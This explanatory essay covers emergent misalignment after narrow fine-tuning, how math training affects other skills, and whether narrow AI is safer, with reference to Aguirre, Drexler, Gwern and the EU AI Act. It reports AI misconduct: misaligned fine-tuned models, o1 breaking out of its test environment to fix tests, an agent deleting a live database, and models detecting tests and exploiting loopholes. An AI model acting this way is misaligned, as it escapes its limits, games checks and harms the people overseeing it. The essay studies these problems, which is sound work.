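1. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They used text from GPT-4o's original training, so the features did not come from the bad advice.
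2. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity on the test questions had risen most after fine-tuning.
3. They artificially strengthened each of these in the original GPT-4o and checked whether its answers became harmful.
4. They weakened the most effective ones in the misaligned models and checked whether the answers improved.

Ten features could both cause and suppress misalignment. The researchers named the most powerful one "toxic persona", after the kind of text that activates it. It was active in every misaligned model they examined.

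Changing the feature changed the behaviour, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. This shows that the feature can produce harmful answers, but not that fine-tuning works only through it. Wang and colleagues also produced the same effect with reinforcement learning, in which the model received only a score for each answer and no examples to copy. This supports the explanation because a single score conveys little information, so the broad change is easier to explain if the trait was already there. Some of these models also mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning, which is further support. Betley and colleagues found the effect in a version of Qwen2.5-Coder that had never been trained as an assistant, so safety training cannot be the sole cause.

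### Replications and objections from 2026

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, used the original model's internal activity to measure how similar 822 prompts were to the training examples. The less similar a prompt was, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The subject of a question should make little difference if fine-tuning simply gives a model an evil character. The researchers averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time, so a single answer is probably harder to predict. Models that were only instructed to be evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also report that they could use a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to predict which questions would produce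 misaligned answers afterwards.

Li and colleagues rewrote medical advice as code, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same. Such changes in format cut the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average.

They also tested whether different datasets strengthen the same trait. For each fine-tuned model, they calculated a direction, the pattern of internal activity that distinguishes its harmful answers from its harmless ones. In one open model, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice were similar, at 0.77 on a scale where 1 means identical, while those for medical advice and insecure code were unrelated, at −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction cut its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code direction raised them to 15.3%. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) points out that even similar directions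 would not show whether the same parts of the network are responsible.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that every harmful dataset brings out the same evil character. They fit a more modest version of the explanation, in which a model has several harmful traits and training strengthens the ones that suit its data, with the greatest effect on prompts similar to that data. Li and colleagues tested open models, so their results do not directly contradict the experiments on GPT-4o.

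The size of the effect varies enormously between models. Domingues and colleagues tested theirs on 3,202 prompts covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination, and left out prompts on the subject of the training data. They calculated

change = (new rate − old rate) / (1 − old rate)

If a model's rate of deception rises from 50% to 70%, the change is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. These are the averages for six of the eight models:

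| Model | Parameters | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 | 14 billion | 0.565 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 0.306 |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 0.236 |
| Qwen3 | 32 billion | 0.197 |
| Gemma 4 | 31 billion | 0.079 |
| Qwen3.8 | 27 billion | 0.001 |

Scores showed no clear relationship with model size, unlike in OpenAI's models. The extreme results need some caution. Ministral also lost general ability, which may explain part of its score. Qwen3.8 may be less resistant than it looks, because LoRA leaves many components of its unusual design untouched. The researchers trained each model only once on each dataset.

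Fine-tuning these models on the original dataset, insecure code, produced an average of 0% misaligned answers to the original eight questions. But it made the models' answers more discriminatory, by 0.18 on the scale above. Eight questions are evidently too few to show that fine-tuning has left a model unaffected.

It is also uncertain how easily developers can repair the damage. Wang and colleagues restored a misaligned model with about 200 harmless examples. In similar experiments, *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the quick recovery came largely from differences in answer length. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, harmful training could misalign the models again.

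### What training on mathematics does to other skills

Narrow fine-tuning can also improve or damage a model's other abilities. Researchers often study this with mathematics, because a program can check the answers. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of Qwen3-14B on mathematics problems. One learned to imitate full solutions written by a larger model, while the other wrote its own solutions and learned by reinforcement from whether the final answer was right.

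Huan and colleagues trained a language model further on mathematics, using either imitation or reinforcement learning. Both methods greatly improved its mathematics. Imitation cut its score for following instructions from 69.2% to 42.3% and its score for programming from 29.7% to 21.9%, while reinforcement learning raised these scores to 70.0% and 40.6%. They concluded that reinforcement learning generalises well, while imitation often makes a model forget other skills.

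Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, repeated the comparison and added Gemma-3-12B, a model from another family. Their scores are percentages, where "RL" stands for reinforcement learning:

| Test | Qwen before | Qwen, imitation | Qwen, RL | Gemma before | Gemma, imitation | Gemma, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 14.3 | 63.0 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 31.4 | 28.4 |
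| Advanced science questions | 42.4 | 56.1 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 32.8 | 35.9 |
| Programming | 29.4 | 18.8 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 8.9 | 30.8 |
| Using software tools | 30.9 | 4.1 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 9.3 | 52.6 |
| Following instructions | 66.2 | 22.0 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 23.9 | 68.1 |
| Refusing the right requests | 74.0 | 24.5 | 66.3 | 77.1 | 48.9 | 75.9 |

Imitation again damaged other skills much more than reinforcement learning did, though it also taught Qwen far more competition mathematics. Reinforcement learning still made Qwen worse at using tools and following instructions, so it does not reliably protect other skills. On two further tests, both models scored 0 after imitation, which suggests that they had stopped answering in the expected form rather than lost all their knowledge. Some of the losses may therefore be less serious than they look.

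The last row shows that even harmless training data can weaken safety. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that training models to imitate long solutions improved their reasoning in other subjects but made them less safe. It also found that performance in other subjects often fell at first and recovered with longer training, so some studies may have stopped training too early.

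Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, explain the difference by how far each method moves a model from its original behaviour. Suppose a model solves a type of problem with algebra 60% of the time and with a diagram 10% of the time, and gets it wrong in the remaining 30%. Reinforcement learning rewards both correct methods, so it might end with 86% algebra and 14% diagrams. Imitating a teacher that always draws diagrams would end with 100% diagrams. The model is now always right in both cases, but the distance from its old behaviour,

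sum of new probability × ln(new probability / old probability)

is 0.36 after reinforcement learning and 2.30 after imitation. Shenfeld and colleagues found that this distance, measured on the new task, determined how much a model forgot. Cheng and colleagues add that reinforcement learning can still do harm if the methods it favours are wrong for another task.

The comparison may also have been unfair to imitation, because a typical experiment uses eight attempts at each problem for reinforcement learning but only one solution for imitation. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) increased the imitation data from about 15,000 solutions to 138,000 to match, and imitation then did about as well as reinforcement learning on reasoning outside mathematics. Imitation with the best mixture of data did better than reinforcement learning, but 90% of that mixture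 came from a model already trained with reinforcement learning. The amount and source of the data seem to matter at least as much as the method.

### A specialised product and a narrow model

A network trained from scratch on chess positions takes in a board and puts out a move, so it cannot answer questions about other subjects. It plays badly in positions that its training has not prepared it for. A fine-tuned language model can still take in any text, and outside its task it draws on everything the original model learned. Its training distribution as a whole is broad, even if its latest training data is narrow. Fine-tuning on a narrow task can therefore have effects far outside it, because it changes traits and skills that the model also uses for other purposes.

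A company can make such a product narrower than the model inside it, for example by blocking questions on other subjects. This restricts what customers can do without removing the model's abilities, so anyone who gets past the block can use them.

Testing these models on their intended task therefore reveals much less than testing a chess network does. A test of how well GPT-4o continued number sequences would not have revealed its harmful answers to other questions, and a tester who asked those questions in a different format might still have missed the problem. The models in the misalignment experiments mostly answered questions, and Betley and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may not predict a model's ability to cause harm in practical situations.

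## Proposals and laws that treat specialised AI as the safer kind

A company can sell a coding assistant as a specialised product even though the general-purpose model inside it has much wider abilities. Campaigners and lawmakers who want to treat narrow AI more leniently therefore need a way to decide which systems qualify. Some look at how many tasks a system can do, others at what people use it for or what it is allowed to access, and these tests often give different results for the same system.

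### The case for building narrow systems

Roman Yampolskiy, a professor at the University of Louisville, argued for narrow AI at a forum in Seoul in September 2026. According to Viet Nam News (2026), he said that a narrow system usually fails within a limited task, while a general-purpose agent operates across many areas and can fail in many more ways. He wants developers to build tools for specific problems, such as protein folding, instead of superintelligence (AI more capable than people). He would regulate those tools as little as possible.

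Go programs fit this description well. KataGo has a serious weakness, but the only consequence is that it can lose games of Go.

Narrow systems are also easier to test. Sun and colleagues tested FourCastNet on hurricanes stronger than any in its training data by removing every strong hurricane from that data and retraining the model. Removing one skill from a large language model's training text would be far harder, because the text may contain that skill in many forms. The developers of the household robot model π0.7 say they already cannot be sure which tasks are new to it.

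Many of the benefits people want from AI may not require general AI. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues this in *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*. Physics already has physicists, he writes, so it needs better instruments more than an artificial physicist. He accepts that some cures would arrive later without general AI and calls this a real loss. But he thinks waiting is better, because people can still build general AI once they know how to control it, but may be unable to undo a disaster.

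This argument is weakest where it infers limited harm from a limited task. Waymo's cars only drive, yet one delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Yampolskiy is lenient only towards tools that people choose to use and that don't harm others. Driverless cars and armed drones would fail that condition however narrow they are, and a protein model might too if someone used it to design a toxin.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

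Aguirre's scheme rates a system on three properties: autonomy (acting independently), generality (the range of things it can do) and intelligence (how well it does them). He wants to prohibit systems that are high in all three, which is how he defines artificial general intelligence (AGI). Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) use the same scheme in the 2026 Singapore Consensus, an agenda for AI safety research with more than 100 contributors. These are examples from the two works:

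| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction bidding bot | High | Low | Low |
| Robotic lawn mower | High | Low | Low |
| Small language model | Low | High | Low |
| AlphaFold | Low | Low | High |
| Future car that drives better than any person | High | Low | High |
| AGI | High | High | High |

Aguirre considers systems that are high in one property the least problematic, and expects those high in two to need major efforts to manage. He adds that a system is not safe just because it is a tool. In his comparison, a chainsaw and a pet tiger can both injure their owner, but only the tiger does so on its own initiative. The risks he lists from tools include help with chemical weapons, mass impersonation of people, job losses and personalised manipulation.

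Bengio and colleagues say the future car would pose a negligible risk of loss of control because of its low generality. This is plausible, since a car that can only drive has few ways to resist its makers. But the scheme does not measure how many people a system could hurt while working as intended or failing in an ordinary way, so a lawn mower and an armed drone might get the same three ratings.

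Developers can also take a general-purpose system and lower one of the properties. Bengio and colleagues describe a method for each:

- To limit autonomy, developers put an agent in a sandbox, a closed environment that restricts what it can affect. In July 2025 an AI agent without adequate limits deleted a company's live database.
- To limit generality, they use machine unlearning, which suppresses a model's abilities in a dangerous field such as biological weapons.
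- To limit intelligence, they match the system to the difficulty of the job. Many people use chatbots for simple questions and summaries that don't require the best model.

They warn that these methods are not always reliable or competitive in practice. Even the best unlearning methods withstand only a few hundred steps of further training by someone trying to restore the ability. In one experiment they cite, filtering text about biological hazards out of the original training data made a model more than ten times as resistant to such attempts as methods applied after training did. This suggests that leaving an ability out from the start is safer than removing it later, which favours narrowly trained systems over general ones that developers have restricted.

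### Many services that together cover every task

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for work on nanotechnology, questioned whether generality has to come in a single system. He proposed that AI would develop as a growing collection of services, each of which does a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, and then stops. Services can also do parts of the work of developing new services, such as collecting data, proposing designs and running tests. Once they can do all of that work, the collection can produce a service for any new demand. It would then be as general as an AGI, though no single service would need long-term goals of its own.

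The household robot system SayCan is a small example, because its language model and movement networks could together handle requests that neither could alone.

One reply is that somebody will connect the services into an agent anyway. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* accepts that tools are probably key components of AI that people can inspect and correct. But it argues that anyone who knows how to build well-behaved agents can probably use the same methods to build badly behaved ones, whether or not the components are tools. The post also quotes a later disclaimer in which Drexler says he assumes that concerns about agents are important.

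Bounded tasks make each service easy to test, but they don't make the whole collection easy to test, because faults can arise in how two services work together. Waymo's school-bus violations came from such a fault. Testing 100 services separately takes 100 sets of tests, but those services form 4,950 pairs.

Developers have also relied less on separate specialised models than one might have expected in 2019, because a single language model can now translate, write programs and plan. This is evidence against a future built mostly from narrow systems, but less clearly against Drexler's view, since a general-purpose model that answers one request and then stops still provides a bounded service.

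### Why tools may turn into agents

In this debate, a tool is a system that leaves the action to a person. Holden Karnofsky, who helped introduce the idea, gave the example of Google Maps, which works out the best route and displays it. The driver then decides whether to follow it. An agent would do the same calculation and then act on the result, so programmers can turn one into the other by changing the last step.

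The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that people will keep making this change. The first reason is economic. If a person's check takes a share h of the time for each decision and the software becomes s times as fast, the whole process speeds up by

1 / (h + (1 − h) / s)

Suppose a human check takes half the time in a process and software takes the rest. Making the software ten times as fast makes the whole process only 1.8 times as fast, and even infinitely fast software could only double its speed. With the tenfold faster software and no human check, the process would be 20 times as fast. In high-speed trading, a firm that kept the check would lose to one that didn't.

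A person working with an AI system may also stop adding anything to its performance. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which people played with the help of a program. At first, grandmasters chose most moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later players let the program propose moves and picked among them. From around 2007, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced click.

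Armed drones are stronger evidence of this pressure than trading or chess, because jamming can cut the operator off from the drone completely. But Ukraine still mostly has people choose the targets, and California's regulators took Waymo's cars off the freeways when they judged the risk too high. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters or of many machines failing together can slow the change, but maintains that the pressure never goes away.

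Gwern's second reason is that agents will also be more intelligent. The argument runs as follows:

1. An agent can always choose to do nothing except answer questions, so it can do whatever a tool can.
2. In some problems it helps to act, for example by choosing which data to collect or how long to think.
3. An agent that has learned when to act will therefore match a tool on some problems and beat it on others.

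SAMPLE, the automated laboratory, supports the second step, because in simulations its planning rule needed far fewer measurements than random choice. AlphaZero's search also benefited greatly from choosing which positions to examine.

But this kind of choice is very different from freedom to act in the world. AlphaZero's search chooses only which calculations to do next, and SAMPLE could choose only from a fixed set of enzymes. A company could give a tool these freedoms and still have a person approve everything it does outside the computer. The first step also compares only what the two systems can do. Someone who wants to avoid a rare disaster may still prefer the tool, because an agent that has not fully learned when to stop can do harm that a tool cannot. The argument shows that a purely passive system will often perform worse, but not that the best system needs broad permission to act.

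*Tools want to become agents* suggests another way a tool could become an agent. If someone asks a tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the available money, energy and influence, the best plan may be to let the AI act, because the AI itself is one of the most useful resources available. This could happen only with a tool that can represent itself and its owner's resources. A chess network cannot suggest this because it outputs only moves.

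*Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training AI to be more effective tends to make it more driven, whether or not the engineers intend this. Its example is o1, an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. Because o1 is a general-purpose language model that could write commands and see the results, the example is weak evidence about AlphaFold. It is more relevant to specialised products made by fine-tuning such a model.

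Even a system that only gives advice can affect the world if enough people follow it. Gwern points out that navigation apps change traffic when thousands of drivers follow their directions, and can make congestion worse by giving each driver the route that looks fastest.

### What a system can do and what it is allowed to do

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to sorting systems by intelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that people should treat AI as a tool they can keep under control, like electricity and other powerful earlier technologies. In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they say that the term "intelligence" conflates capability and power. Capability is what a system can do, while power is how much it can change its surroundings, which depends largely on what people connect it to.

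By this standard, a very capable program with no access to anything may be safer than a crude one that controls a chemical plant. Narayanan and Kapoor write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that many limits on an AI system's power are, and should be, outside the system. A program cannot remove such limits by improving its own design. For example, better driving software would not lift Waymo's freeway ban without the regulator's agreement.

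This explains the cases in the preceding sections better than narrowness does. The same target-tracking software could follow a vehicle for a film crew or guide an explosive. Yampolskiy makes a partly similar distinction, saying that the main problem begins when a tool becomes an agent with access to someone's email and money.

The approach depends on people being able to enforce the limits. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that controlling AI without first giving it the right values "doesn't even seem particularly hard", though they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong. Bengio and colleagues, writing in July 2026, are less confident. They report that models can now often detect when someone is testing them and find loopholes in the tests, and call behaviour that undermines control a difficult challenge in practice. These problems concern general-purpose models. External limits should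 be easier to enforce on a narrow system that has no representation of them, so limiting a system and keeping it narrow work better together than either does alone.

### How the EU AI Act draws the line

The EU's AI Act has no category for narrow AI. It sets one group of duties for general-purpose models and another for particular uses, whatever kind of AI is involved.

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, give information to companies that build on them, follow copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer of such a model must also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025.

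The Act's rules on uses cover many narrow systems. They ban some uses outright, such as most software that infers employees' emotions at work. They class others as high-risk, including ranking job applicants, marking exams, assessing credit and deciding asylum claims. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout the product's life, check their data, keep records, allow for human oversight and meet standards of accuracy and security. The provider of a small program that only ranks job applications therefore has far stricter duties than the provider of a chatbot that writes poems.

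A system on the high-risk list can be exempt from the duties if it performs only a "narrow procedural task", such as sorting incoming documents into categories, and does not profile people. The exemption depends on how little the task influences decisions about people, so a model trained only to recommend which applicants to reject would not qualify.

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but National Law Review reports that amendments in force since July have postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI used as a safety component in regulated products. Cars and aircraft fall mainly under their own safety laws, and the Act does not apply to systems used solely for military purposes, so it largely excludes two of the riskiest kinds of specialised system.

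Neither set of rules fully covers fine-tuned models. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on a model developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on the 6,000 examples of insecure code that made it misaligned would have used far less. The original developer still has duties, but they concern the model as it was before the change. Unless the new product has a high-risk use, perhaps nobody is required to look for new behaviour outside its intended task.

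### Where a biological design tool falls

A model that designs proteins is hard to classify under the Act. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts similar models as general-purpose, but the Commission's guidelines suggest that a protein model is not. Under their indicative test, a model is general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ calculations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A protein model generates none of these. The guidelines also exclude models built for one kind of task, such as playing chess or modelling the weather, even if they exceed the computing threshold.

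Protein design is not on the list of high-risk uses either, and the Act exempts AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research, as many biological models are. A protein-design tool could therefore avoid both sets of duties, even if someone could use it to design a toxin.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for the most powerful general-purpose models lists chemical and biological weapons among the risks that developers should assess. A company might therefore test its chatbot for dangerous biological advice, while the developer of a specialised design tool that the chatbot could help someone use has no duty to assess such risks.

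President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI took the opposite approach and treated specialisation in a dangerous subject as a reason for earlier scrutiny. It required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, but lowered the threshold to 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A threshold based on subject would fit the evidence on harmful uses better than one based on generality, though computing power is still a crude measure of what a biological model can do.

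### A moratorium that exempts narrow AI

Aguirre proposes to "close the Gates" to AGI and superintelligence while leaving other AI open to development. The ban would cover only systems that are high in autonomy, generality and intelligence all at once, so it would exempt a wide range of AI. The proposal also explicitly allows composite systems, which combine several AI components with ordinary software. No component may be close to AGI, but the whole system may be both general and highly capable as long as it remains "strictly controllable".

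He sets two conditions for this. People must stay closely involved and not hand over important decisions, and any system that acts by itself must have a guarantee that limits what it can do. He defines this guarantee as a probability of failure and a reason to believe that figure. Engineers already produce such figures for other safety-critical machines, and he hopes mathematical proofs will eventually provide them for AI.

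The proposal and the EU's Act give different answers for systems assembled entirely from narrow parts. The following classifications apply the wording of each to invented examples:

| Assembled system | Aguirre's proposal | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Protein model with a person running each experiment | Allowed, high only in intelligence | Probably exempt as research |
| The same model with a planner and robots that choose and run experiments | Allowed with strong safeguards, high in autonomy and intelligence | Probably exempt as research |
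| 100 narrow services for different jobs, with a person making the important decisions | Allowed with strong safeguards, high in generality and intelligence | No general-purpose duties |
| The same 100 services, acting without approval | Prohibited, high in all three | No general-purpose duties |

The last column follows from the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI system as one *based on a general-purpose AI model*. If none of the 100 services contains such a model, the collection is not a general-purpose system under the Act, however many jobs it can do. It would still have to meet the high-risk rules for any listed use. In practice, the program that assigns jobs to the services would probably be a language model, which would bring the collection within the definition. But the developer's duties would then concern the language model, which might be the least dangerous part of the collection.

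Aguirre's wording covers the assembled system better because it applies to the whole. It is harder to enforce, though, because the third and fourth systems in the table could contain the same software except for a setting that requires a person's approval. The proposal also does not specify how many jobs make a collection highly general, so a lawyer could dispute whether 20 or 50 services are enough. Caps on computing power, which Aguirre also supports, would not solve this problem if they applied to each model separately, because every model could stay below the cap.

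The guarantee is harder to provide for larger systems. If a job passes through 20 services and each fails independently once in 1,000 times, the job will fail about 2% of the time. That figure may be badly wrong if the failures are connected, as when one service's error causes an error in the next.

Narayanan, in a presentation also called *AI as Normal Technology*, objects more broadly to restrictions of this kind. He argues that many proposed defences against superintelligence concentrate power in governments and a few companies, and that blocking a technology makes the shock more sudden when it eventually spreads. Aguirre shares the worry about concentrated power and suggests public ownership and AI assistants with a legal duty to their users. But he opposes unrestricted release of powerful models, including powerful tools, because anyone who can modify a model can usually remove its safeguards.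 So although he exempts narrow AI from the ban, he would still restrict who can obtain the most dangerous tools.
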